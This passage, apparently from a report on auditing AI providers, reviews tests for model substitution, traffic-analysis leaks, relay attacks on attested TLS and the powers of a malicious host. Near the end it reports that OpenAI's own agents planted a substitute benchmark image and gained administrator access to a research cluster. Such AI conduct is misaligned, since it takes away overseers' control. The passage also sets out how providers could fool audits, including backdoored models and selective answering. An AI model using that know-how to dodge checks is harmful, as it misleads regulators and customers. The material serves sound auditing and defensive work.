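To find out whether a cheaper model is writing the loan advice, the regulator has to recognise a model from its replies. To measure how well this works, researchers simulate a substitution by replacing some or all of a known model's replies with another model's, then count how often a test raises an alarm. They also run the test on the genuine model alone, where every alarm is false. Most studies set the test so that, when an endpoint (the address that receives the auditor's requests) serves only the genuine model, the false-alarm rate should be no more than 5 per cent.

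Unlike auditors of a commercial service, the researchers know whether the model was substituted. However, the simulated provider uses only the substitution methods they thought of. In most of these experiments, it replaces replies at random, regardless of the questions.

Every test also needs a reference model, a trusted copy or record of the model the provider claims to run. If the developer has published the model, the auditor can run a copy. For a closed model, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the developer's own API as the reference when auditing resellers. The loan regulator could do this if the provider buys its model from a large developer. This would not reveal a substitution made by the developer, because the reference would come from that same developer.

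### How the tests compare replies

An auditor can send the same questions to both endpoints and test whether the two sets of replies could have a common source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin formalised this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), and released a million replies from five models for trying out such tests. Later researchers usually copy the version that compares replies character by character. If replies from the same endpoint resemble each other more than replies from different endpoints do, the models probably differ. To judge how large a difference chance alone can produce, the auditor shuffles the endpoint labels on the replies several hundred times and recalculates the difference each time.

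The rank-based uniformity test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sends each question once to the suspect API and 100 times to a local copy of the claimed model. At every point in a reply, the local copy ranks all possible next tokens (words or parts of words) from most to least likely. The test scores each reply by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks, then finds the place of the suspect's score among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, every place is equally likely, so the places for 100 questions should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The places of a different model's scores tend to bunch together.

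A third method works with token probabilities. Commercial APIs often return only text, so the auditor feeds each reply into a local copy and reads off the probability that the copy would have given each token. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how surprising each token is (the negative logarithm of its probability) and subtract the surprise that the copy would expect on average at that point. For a reply of *L* tokens, the score is

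*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup>)

where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the surprise of token *t*, *H*<sub>*t*</sub> its expected value and σ<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup> its variance, and both sums run over all *L* tokens. Genuine replies should score around 0, and under the usual bell-curve approximation only about one in 740 should score above 3. The test counts the replies above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

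The remaining tests identify a model by its habits. Language models are bad at inventing random numbers, and each has its own biases. IRIS, the test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asks for random digits or coin flips. It then feeds 179 features of the answers, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs are, to a program trained to tell models apart. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Wang and colleagues test models that operate other software by offering them several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and recording which one each model picks. This works even when the service returns only the chosen action.

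### Replacing the whole model

If a provider replaces the model completely and does not try to hide it, these tests nearly always detect the change. Wang and colleagues compared 36 published models in all 630 pairs, using 20 tool-choice situations and 50 requests for each. Their test, the character comparison and the rank test all distinguished every pair. When they compared each model with itself, the rank test wrongly reported a difference for 2 of the 36, and the other two tests for none. That is a small sample for measuring false alarms, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of 8 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing none in 36 trials.

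Miao and colleagues report high detection rates with only five questions and 250 requests per audit. They tested 240 combinations of claimed and substituted models, drawn from 16 models in 10 families. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, excluding the cost of the stored reference replies, which the auditor can reuse.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* set a harder task, telling apart six sizes of one model family, Qwen3. The results depended heavily on the request. Some requests for a sequence of random symbols needed only one reply to rank a substitute as more suspicious than the genuine model at least 95 per cent of the time. Requests for a single coin flip did not reach that rate even with 48 replies, because two models can differ only in how often they say heads. On 17 commercial and open models, eight requests for strings of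 eight digits gave a ranking accuracy of 99 per cent. The test also identified the responding model correctly in 68 per cent of cases after one request and in 98 per cent after 32.

A provider that used one cheaper model to answer all 500 of the regulator's questions would therefore run a large risk of being caught if the regulator had a reference model and thought to check.

### Compressing or altering the same model

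A provider can also run the claimed model at lower numerical precision, typically storing its internal numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed model has the same training and mostly the same behaviour, so the evidence of substitution is much weaker.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* measured how often an audit detects a compressed model substituted for the genuine one. It used three small models, with 100 requests per audit and replies of at most 30 tokens. The simulated provider mixed replies from the compressed and genuine models in proportions from none to all, and the paper reports the detection rate averaged over those proportions. A test that always detected the substitution when at least 36 per cent of replies came from the compressed model, and never below that, would score 0.64. A test that raised alarms at random 5 per cent of the time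 would score 0.05.

| Model | Compressed to 4 bits: rank test | 4 bits: character comparison | Compressed to 8 bits: rank test | 8 bits: character comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With 8-bit compression of Mistral and Gemma, the rank test did no better than raising alarms at random. Its score also varied with the kind of question. For Gemma at 4 bits, it was 0.39 on everyday conversation, 0.30 on mathematics and 0.14 on programming. An auditor who applied the error rate from one kind of question to another, such as loan advice, could be badly wrong.

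Tests of writing style seem to do even worse. The same paper reports that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the 2025 study of substitution, found that a classifier trained on model styles could not recognise compressed versions.

Changes that affect what a model is willing to say are easier to detect. When the simulated provider secretly added instructions meant to make Mistral or Gemma ignore their safety rules, the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The test also detected extra training on 500 examples, whether harmless or harmful, within the first pass through them.

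Researchers disagree about whether compressing a model counts as substitution. The rank test's designers treat a 4-bit model as a substitute, while Mei and colleagues include 4-bit and 8-bit versions among the legitimate deployments that their test should accept. On short replies, their test raised an alarm in at most 1.3 per cent of audits of services that openly offered 4-bit models. A regulator has to settle what the provider promised before choosing between these tests, because accepting a 4-bit model is a correct result for Mei and colleagues' test but an error for the rank test.

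### Replacing a small share of the replies

A provider that replaces only one reply in ten gives up most of the savings but is much harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tested partial substitution by mixing real replies from 17 models. In one analysis, the typical number of requests needed for 95 per cent ranking accuracy was about 8 when the provider replaced 40 per cent of replies, 16 at 20 per cent, 32 at 10 per cent and 64 at 5 per cent. This is the favourable case of the partial-substitution formula, in which halving the share of replaced replies doubles the number of requests needed.

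The audit the paper proposes for actual use is more cautious. With 80 requests and 30 per cent of replies replaced, it detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average, and it raised false alarms in 1.7 per cent of audits where no replies had been replaced. The 85 per cent average covers only 218 of the 272 combinations of models. The other 54 had failed a preliminary check of whether the test could separate the two models, mostly because the models were closely related or the claimed model's replies had no distinctive features. If the test detected no substitutions in those 54, the average over all combinations would be 68 per cent. An auditor can run the same check in advance, and so avoid treating the lack of an alarm from an unsuitable test as evidence that the model is genuine.

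When the test had examples of the substitute model's replies, it could estimate the share of replies that had been replaced to within about 4 percentage points. Without those examples, the detection rate fell only from 85 to 78 per cent, but the test could estimate only the minimum share replaced.

Mei and colleagues tested smaller shares of substituted replies on newer models, using 200 requests per audit. Their simulated provider claimed to serve either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it but mixed in replies from other models. The table gives the detection rate for Qwen3.8-27B when the provider replaced 10 per cent of the replies. Short replies had at most 30 tokens. Long replies had up to 400 and were generated with each service's default settings, which an ordinary customer would use.

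| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an independent service | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from its developer's service | 42% | 0% |
| Sibling that uses only part of its network for each token | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |

The thresholds help to explain the low detection rates. On short replies, the test raised an alarm only if more than 7 of the 200 replies scored above 3. At 10 per cent replacement, about 20 replies come from the substituted model, so roughly 8 of them have to score above 3. At 5 per cent there are only about 10, and the detection rate for the previous release from the independent service fell to 9 per cent. Doubling the audit to 400 requests raised the detection rate for that release at 10 per cent replacement from 33 to 62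 per cent.

The zero in the table is more worrying. It is for the same older model as the row above, but from another service, and sending more requests did not help. Even when a quarter of the long replies came from this model, the test detected the substitution in only 7 per cent of audits. How a service runs a substitute can evidently affect detection as much as which model it is. However, an older model of the same size takes about as much computation as the new one, so substituting it would save the provider little unless its price were lower. The siblings that are cheaper to run were much easier to detect.

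When 10 per cent of Gemma's replies were replaced, the detection rate was at least 89 per cent for every substitute. The researchers mixed the substitutes' replies with genuine ones they had generated themselves under standard settings. A real provider that uses unusual settings might be harder to judge.

A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has that rate only if the auditor checks the result once, after a fixed number of replies. An auditor who checks after every reply and stops at the first alarm has many more chances to be wrong. *SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) presents a test that allows for repeated checking. For each assumption to be tested, such as "the provider replaces 10 per cent", the auditor simulates a few replies and divides the score of the real reply by the average score of the real and simulated replies together. If the assumption is true, this ratio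 averages exactly 1. The auditor multiplies the ratios as replies come in and rejects the assumption if the product ever reaches 20. A theorem by Jean Ville limits the chance of ever rejecting a true assumption to 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks. In an experiment on model routing with real replies, the method's error rate stayed within its guaranteed limit under continuous checking, whereas the error rates of methods designed for a fixed sample did not.

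### Honest endpoints that look dishonest

Two honest providers can run the same model and produce measurably different text. Each chooses the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. They may also exclude unlikely words, penalise repetition or add their own instructions before every customer's message, and they usually don't document these choices. Hardware can also change the text. When the rank test's designers moved Llama from one type of graphics processor to another, their test reported a difference in 9 per cent of trials and the character comparison did so in 14 per cent, although the target for both was 5 per cent.

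A single missing space can cause a false accusation of model substitution. In the same experiments, the character comparison flagged one company's Mistral service in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every other character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the comparison flagged the service in 21 per cent of trials.

Added instructions cause more trouble because they change the words themselves. When Wang and colleagues added provider-style instructions to five genuine models, the character comparison wrongly reported a substitution in 67 per cent of cases and the rank test in 53 per cent, against 7 per cent for their own test of tool choices. Suppose 10 of 100 providers cheat and the 90 honest ones all add such instructions. A test that catches all 10 cheats would also accuse about 48 honest providers if its false-alarm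 rate were 53 per cent, or about 6 if it were 7 per cent.

These figures come from the designers of the tool-choice test. Because the test hardly reacts to added instructions, it may also miss harmful ones, which the rank test was good at finding. The loan assistant certainly has added instructions, since somebody told it to advise on loans. Comparing it with the bare model would probably raise an alarm that proved nothing. The regulator would do better to obtain the instructions, give them to the reference model and then compare the two, although it would still have to trust that the provider had handed over the right ones.

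Mei and colleagues take two steps to avoid mistaking a provider's legitimate settings for a substituted model. Before counting surprising replies, they find the temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical of the claimed model. This removes much of the effect of a provider's settings, which tend to shift all replies together, while a reply from another model usually remains unusual at any temperature. They then run the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and set the alarm threshold high enough that none of them triggers it.

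The rate of false accusations depends on which configurations the test includes. Without the penalties on repetition, the test falsely flagged Qwen's own developer in 27 per cent of audits with short replies, because the developer's service applies such a penalty. With the penalties included, no honest endpoint in that group was flagged in more than 3.5 per cent of audits. The highest rate among all 26 endpoints classed as honest was 6.9 per cent. The researchers judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a short check of whether the service obeyed the temperature setting, so a provider that quietly substituted replies and passed the test would have counted as a success for the test.

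A service that openly added its own instructions fell outside the prepared range. The test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones.

Allowing for honest variation also makes cheating harder to detect. Without the temperature adjustment, the threshold had to be so high that the test detected nothing in three of the four main experiments. When Mei and colleagues required adapted versions of the character comparison and the rank test to accept the same range of configurations, neither detected any of the main substitutes at 10 per cent replacement. Those two tests had recognised every complete replacement in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Published detection rates are therefore hard to compare unless the replaced share and the tolerated settings are the same, and the designers of a new test usually choose both.

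A test that examines only replies can't identify the cause of a difference in them. Miao and colleagues write that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from added search results, tools or other changes to the service. An alarm gives the regulator grounds to ask the provider for an explanation, but only weak grounds for a fine.

### Providers that recognise the test

The tests that need the fewest requests are also the easiest to spot. IRIS sends the same request for random symbols 80 times, and Miao and colleagues send five simple questions about 50 times each. Customers of a loan assistant, for example, rarely ask for random digits, so an audit-aware provider could easily pick out these requests. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their method of estimating the share of requests answered by a substituted model assumes that the provider treats all requests alike.

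The rank test gives up some of this efficiency to make the audit harder to detect. It takes its questions from real conversations with ChatGPT and asks each one only once. Its designers point out that a repeated question can reveal an auditor, because many services store their work on earlier prompts for reuse. They did not try the test against a provider that knew exactly how it worked. Such a provider could identify which questions were likely to produce scores that reveal the substitution, and answer only those with the genuine model.

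*Trust from afar* (2026) tested a responder that switches models, along with fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored versions of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It compared each with a trusted original. A backdoored model misbehaves only on trigger inputs, like the unsafe model in Srivastava's proof. The number of queries needed to detect a change depended mainly on the kind of challenge, and less on how the model had been modified. The switching responder passed challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single challenge that mixed several kinds exposed it. The backdoored model passed every ordinary type of challenge, but one query designed with the trigger in mind exposed it.

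An auditor seldom knows the trigger, so that last success is little evidence that auditors could find a backdoor in a commercial service. The query counts come from GPT-2 and may not hold for much larger models. But *Trust from afar* also concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out a switch of models during an audit. This conclusion agrees with the mathematical results on audit-aware providers, which hold for models of any size. The paper therefore adds a cryptographic proof that ties each reply to a fixed model.

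### Imitation and the choice of questions

A provider may also try to make the substitute itself look genuine. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that a provider can cheaply tune a weaker model to pass known identity tests while keeping it useful to customers.

The same paper proves a limit on such imitation. Large parts of a language model are matrices, grids of numbers that transform one list of numbers into another. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in its output. The proof assumes that a matrix in the strong model has a higher rank than the corresponding matrix in the weak model. Tuning that takes little compute adds a low-rank correction to the weak matrix. If the strong matrix has rank *k*<sub>1</sub>, the weak one *k*<sub>2</sub> and the correction *r*, and *r* is smaller than *k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>,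 the corrected matrix cannot equal the strong one. With ranks of 1,000 and 600 and a correction of rank 16, for example, the two still differ in at least 384 independent directions. They therefore give different results on some input, and the proof gives a minimum size for that difference.

Under these assumptions, a lightly tuned weak model cannot match the strong one on all inputs. However, the theorem concerns a single matrix inside the network, and a difference there may not change the reply. The theorem also doesn't show which input the auditor should try, and it doesn't cover a provider that pays for full retraining.

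Another of the paper's theorems, more useful for choosing questions, shows that the best possible imitation can come very close, on average, when the questions vary in only a few ways, because a small correction can then cover nearly all the variation. Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider knows the auditor's method and the kind of question, but not the exact questions. They think this is realistic because a credible audit has to publish its method. Fresh questions are therefore not enough if they all come from one narrow family, such as requests for random digits.

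Auditors therefore need questions that are broad as well as fresh, unpredictable and similar to ordinary use.

The regulator may not need a separate set of identity questions. The rank test and the test by Mei and colleagues both work on replies to ordinary requests, so the regulator could apply either to the loan advice it has already collected, if it can run a copy of the claimed model. It would first have to measure the false-alarm rate on loan questions, with the assistant's instructions in place. The 500 questions would also need more variety than a fairness audit normally needs. Fairness audits often use pairs of borrowers who differ only in gender, and a provider that receives the same story once about a man and once about a woman can guess that it is being audited.

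## Measurements and protocol analyses of interception

When the regulator tests the loan assistant's replies, it assumes it knows where they came from and who else has seen the questions. Interception can make it wrong about both. What an attacker can do depends on its position. An outsider may watch the encrypted traffic and an intermediary may relay it, while the provider receives the questions in readable form.

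### Three positions on the connection

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for web traffic, encrypts the regulator's messages. When a connection opens, the regulator's computer and the server exchange one-time key shares, from which both can calculate the same secret, but an onlooker who sees both shares cannot. The server also uses a certificate to prove that it belongs to the address the regulator asked for. The two sides then encrypt everything they send with keys derived from the secret.

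| Position | Example in the loan audit | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Someone on the same Wi-Fi, or a telecoms company | Addresses, and the sizes and times of packets | Nothing without the change being noticed, though it can delay or cut the connection |
| Intermediary that forwards packets unopened | A load balancer | The same as the outsider | The same as the outsider |
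| Intermediary that ends the TLS connection | A reseller | Every question and answer | Any question or answer |
| Provider | The company that offers the assistant | Every question and answer | Any answer |

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe both kinds of intermediary in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. A gateway that terminates the regulator's TLS connection opens another one to the machine behind it. The regulator cannot detect this from its own connection because the gateway's certificate is valid.

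TLS cannot hide the questions from the provider, even with longer keys or a newer version of the protocol, because the provider holds the keys at its end and needs the plaintext to produce an answer.

### What Whisper Leak measured

TLS hides a message's content but not its length, since an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a roughly constant amount. Most language model services stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If the assistant writes "You should apply", an outsider may therefore see three packets whose sizes reveal words of three, six and five letters. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess replies from such sequences. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27 per cent of replies and inferred the topic of 53 per cent.

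Some services send several tokens at a time, which hides the length of each one. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, asked whether an outsider could still recognise the topic of a question. They tested 28 models from providers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Mistral and DeepSeek. The only target topic was the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it, sent each version 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each reply they recorded only the packet sizes and the time between packets. They then trained classifiers to pick out the target topic, and tested them on 20 versions of the question not used in training.

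The researchers scored each classifier by its precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic), averaged over settings from strict to lenient. In their table, the best classifier scored above 98 per cent on 12 of the 28 models, although they give the number as 17 in the text. The lowest score was 71.2 per cent, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing did. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100 per cent using only sizes and 64.3 per cent using only times.

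Nearly half the conversations in this experiment were about money laundering, a far higher share than a telecoms company would see. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a ratio of one target conversation to 10,000 others. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could catch between 5 and 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection rests on a small sample. For four of the 17 models, the estimated precision falls from 100 to 10.5 per cent if the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the target conversations. One false alarm in about 2,300 unrelated test questions is enough to produce this fall, because at that rate 10,000 unrelated conversations would set off about 4.3 false alarms for every 0.5 correct ones. A precision of 100 per cent therefore seems to mean no false alarms in roughly 2,300 questions, which are too few to show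 what would happen with 10,000 conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

### Countermeasures and what remained

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced protections by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined, and several never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed piece of a reply, and Mistral does something similar. The researchers tested this padding and two alternatives on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

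| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Inserting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These reductions look small, but *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the work, concludes that padding has removed the practical risk on its Azure service. That conclusion is consistent with small reductions if the eavesdropper is looking for something rare. In the main experiment, five models scored between 89 and 94 per cent. If one conversation in 10,000 were a target, an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of the targets on those models would have had more than 40 false alarms for each correct one.

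An auditor benefits less from this. An eavesdropper who knows the regulator's network address doesn't have to pick out its traffic from other users', and if half of the regulator's questions concern one topic, a classifier that scores 93 per cent is still useful. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested a more even mix of this kind. They sorted encrypted traffic into six categories of prompt, such as programming and summarising, and were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. They ran the models on their own server and used only ten prompts per category, so the figure may not carry over to commercial services or a wider range of questions.

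An outsider who could reliably guess the topic would still learn little about the loan audit, because all 500 questions are about loans. To prepare the assistant for a question, an attacker would need to know the invented borrower's income, debts and gender. McDonald and Bar Or trained their classifier to treat 100 wordings as the same thing rather than tell them apart. Interception could reveal more about an audit of a general-purpose model, since the traffic might show when the auditor moved from questions about bias to questions about weapons.

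An outsider may be able to learn more than topics. Replies often repeat details from the question, so reconstructing replies as Weiss and colleagues did could expose part of the question too. Pouryousef and colleagues also mention NetEcho, an attack that reconstructs both prompts and replies by probing a service beforehand and matching traffic to text. An auditor doesn't need to watch the words appear, so the regulator can easily reduce the leak by turning streaming off, which Microsoft also suggests to worried users. An outsider would then see little more than the total length of each reply and the time it took.

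Interception by an outsider is a minor threat in most audits. An outsider who recovered the questions could harm the audit mainly by passing them to the provider, which can already read them.

### Replay and relay attacks

Suppose the regulator now insists that the assistant run in a trusted execution environment and prove it by attestation, with a statement signed by the hardware. An attacker who cannot forge the signature may still be able to reuse a genuine statement. A replay attack takes two steps:

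1. In January, a protected machine sends the regulator a signed statement that it runs the approved software, and the attacker keeps a copy.
2. In March, the regulator connects to an ordinary machine, which sends the January statement again.

The regulator can stop this by sending a fresh random number, known as a nonce, with each request. The hardware has to include that number, say 58213, in what it signs. The January statement contains a different number, so the regulator rejects it.

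A relay attack gets round the fresh number by asking a genuine machine to sign it:

1. The regulator connects to the attacker's ordinary machine and sends 58213.
2. The ordinary machine forwards 58213 to a protected machine somewhere else.
3. The protected machine signs 58213 together with a description of its approved software, and returns the statement.
4. The ordinary machine passes the statement on to the regulator.
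5. The regulator finds a valid signature and a fresh number, and sends its questions to the ordinary machine.

The statement is true, but it describes a different machine from the one that receives the questions. Gu and colleagues add that the attacker can forward each question to the genuine service and return its answer. The attacker still reads every question, and no test on the answers can detect the attack because the answers are genuine.

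To stop a relay, the attestation has to include something that ties it to the regulator's own connection. Designers have tried to do this by building attestation into TLS, a combination known as attested TLS.

### Formal analyses of attested TLS

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, ASIA CCS 2026) analyses two such designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft Internet standard. Both send attestation in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any protected machine in the world that runs the same software. An attacker who has broken into one such machine could use it against every connection of this kind.

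Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, regards diversion as less serious, arguing that if two machines run the same approved software on sound hardware, reaching the wrong one is harmful only if the attacker can physically tamper with it. Sakurai proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine sign its processor's unique identifier, so that a client can check who manages the machine. This check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. It would reassure a customer who trusts the organisation, but in the loan audit that organisation would be the provider, which is the suspect. The regulator would do better to get the signature from a cloud company that owns the machines.

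In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied designs that send the attestation during the handshake, the exchange that opens a TLS connection. They examined seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, using ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for possible attacks. All seven allowed relays. The keys that encrypt the regulator's questions depend on every handshake message up to the server's last one. The attestation goes out before that message, so it cannot cover those keys.

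The difficulty of the attack depends on what the attestation contains. If it contains only the client's random number, the attacker only needs to forward that number, as in the five steps above. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the protected machine. The published vulnerability is of this harder kind. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, a copy of the entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, concerns CoCoS, a system for running AI in protected hardware. Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 bound the attestation to a temporary key but not to the TLS connection, so anyone who extracted that key could relay the attestation. The entry rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high.

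*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the discoverers told the vendor about the flaw on 7 October 2025, but that it was not publicly catalogued until 26 March 2026. An auditor who used CoCoS between those dates could have relied on an attestation that other people already knew to be weak. An expert review would not necessarily have helped. According to a talk by Sardar, also called *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, the security firm Trail of Bits had examined Meta's AI service at length without finding the relay attacks.

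Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues want developers to attest after the handshake, when the final keys exist. Their document is a draft, not an agreed standard, and the formal analysis of their alternative was still under way when Sardar described it. One vendor, Privasys, switched to attesting after the handshake in September 2026.

### TLSLatch and the cost of binding

Gu and colleagues' TLSLatch adds attestation to an existing TLS service without changing the application. An observer program inside the protected machine records the one-time key share that the machine sends when a connection opens. The hardware then signs a fingerprint of that share. The regulator's computer calculates the fingerprint of the share it received and sends no questions until this matches the signed fingerprint.

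An attacker in the middle cannot read the exchange, even if it has stolen the key to the provider's certificate. If it sends its own key share, the fingerprints differ and the regulator's computer sends no questions. If it forwards the genuine share, the fingerprints match, but the attacker cannot decrypt what follows because it doesn't know the secret behind the share.

Gu and colleagues' proof assumes that the secret behind the share never leaves the protected machine and that the observer program approves only shares made there. Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding must include a secret shared by both ends to stop relays, whereas TLSLatch signs a public value and relies on the observer. TLSLatch is not among the seven bindings Sardar and colleagues examined, so a regulator who wanted to use it would have good reason to ask for the same kind of analysis first.

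TLSLatch is fast enough for an audit. On three operating systems, it added between 2.9 and 5.8 milliseconds to a short request. Even if the regulator opened a new connection for each of its 500 questions, the total delay would be at most 3 seconds. TLSLatch slows a busy public service much more, because the hardware needs about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each attestation. With 64 requests running at once, the test server handled 271 new connections a second, less than a tenth of its rate with plain TLS.

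To avoid this bottleneck, Gu and colleagues offer a batch mode that sends requests immediately and checks the connections afterwards in groups. It reached 94 per cent of the speed of plain TLS. With a check every 5 seconds, the oldest connection in a group waited about 4.5 seconds for confirmation. At the measured rate of 2,894 requests a second, the regulator could have sent all 500 questions in less than a fifth of a second. If the check then failed, the regulator would learn that somebody might have read the questions only after it had sent them all.

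### Keeping the questions from the provider

Binding the attestation to the connection shows the regulator which software receives its questions. If the provider wrote that software to save every question, the provider will have the questions even though the attestation is accurate. To limit what the provider can do with them, the regulator can use each question only once, disguise itself as a customer, or run the test where the provider cannot read it.

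Single-use questions prevent the provider from preparing for the next audit. Suppose the regulator has written 10,000 questions and draws 500 at random for each audit, returning them afterwards. After ten audits the provider has seen 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent, of the collection, so it will recognise around 200 questions in the eleventh. If the regulator instead discards each question after use, the collection lasts 20 audits and the provider recognises none of the questions. However, a change in the results may then come from the new questions rather than the assistant. The regulator could repeat a few old questions to check, as long as it assumes that the provider knows them.

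Using each question only once doesn't stop an audit-aware provider, which can send even a new question to the genuine model. Ordinary-looking accounts address this problem, and they work best with questions that resemble everyday use, like those in the rank-based test. But a real borrower asks only a handful of questions, so 500 from one account in an afternoon would stand out. At ten questions per account, the regulator would need 50 accounts, and a shared payment card or network address could link them.

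The disguise also lasts only until the regulator publishes its report. The provider then knows that an audit took place and roughly when, and can search its logs for the questions. A regulator who tests through customer accounts should therefore still treat every question as used.

Only the third option keeps the text of the questions from the provider. The provider's model runs in protected hardware, as in *Attestable Audits*, and the regulator sends its questions over a connection that ends inside that hardware. This works only if the attestation is bound to the connection, the hardware withstands physical attack, and someone other than the provider checks that the software keeps no copies. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that in some designs attestation covers the protected area but not the ordinary program that calls it. If the loan assistant's web server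 received each question and then passed it to a protected model, the provider could read the questions on the server while the attestation remained valid.

When all of this works, the provider can only watch encrypted traffic, as an outsider would, and the Whisper Leak results become much more relevant. The provider is unusually well placed for such an attack because it can run its own model on thousands of likely questions and record the traffic each one produces. The regulator would therefore want to turn off streaming and pad the replies in this arrangement too. The regulator would also have tested only the copy of the model in the protected machine, so the results would be informative to customers only if their own requests go to that machine or to one that demonstrably runs the same software.

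### Why a leak is permanent

Leaked questions remain useful to the provider for as long as the regulator or anyone else keeps asking them, whereas a stolen password becomes useless as soon as its owner changes it. The provider may promise to delete its copies, but nobody can verify that it has found them all. Deleting them also does not undo any training the provider has already done on the questions.

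The regulator may well detect the leak. Suppose the assistant gives acceptable answers to 99 per cent of 250 old questions and to 90 per cent of 250 new ones of similar difficulty. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large. But the old set would still be compromised, so the regulator would have to write another. Changing the names and incomes would not be enough, because a provider that has seen the old questions also knows their pattern.

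If an employee of the regulator sent the questions to the provider in June, the results from March are still sound but those from September are not. If nobody can establish the date of the leak, every result from that set of questions is in doubt, so the regulator should record who has had access to the questions from the day it writes them.

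## Laboratory evidence on compromised hosts

Whoever controls the machine that receives an audit's questions can read them and decide what answers to send back, even if nobody leaked the questions beforehand or could read them in transit. Host-level attacks are hard to study in the field because the organisation that holds the evidence is often the one under suspicion. Most public evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers attack their own machines.

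### What control of the host allows

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) sets out the powers of a malicious host. It discusses AI agents that run on other people's computers and manage money or settle disputes, and it cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. A malicious host has the same powers in an audit. The table assumes that something on the machine signs every answer the claimed model gave, with a signature the host cannot forge.

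| What the host can do | Example in the loan audit | Would the signature expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | The cheaper model writes the advice | Yes |
| Alter the inputs | An added line tells the assistant to ignore the borrower's gender | Yes, if the signature also covers the question |
| Invent outputs | The host writes an encouraging reply that no model produced | Yes |
| Suppress outputs | The host reports a lost connection instead of a damaging reply | No |
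| Select results | The host asks a question twice and sends the better reply | No |

Selection is difficult for the regulator to handle because every reply it receives is genuine. Suppose the assistant encourages 60 per cent of the men, and each woman's question has an even chance of an encouraging reply. About 125 of the 250 women then get a discouraging reply. If the host asks 50 of those questions again and sends the second reply, about 25 become encouraging, which closes the gap of 10 percentage points. To prevent this, the regulator has to control how often the model runs. It can count a missing answer as a failure and allow only the repeats it requests. Grigor and colleagues don't claim to solve this part of the problem, and their guarantees cover only the results the host eventually delivers.

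The attacker need not be the provider. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident describes how the company's own agents planted a substitute for a trusted benchmark image in an internal cache and later gained administrator access to a research cluster. Nothing is known to have run the substitute image.

### Why software on the same machine cannot settle the matter

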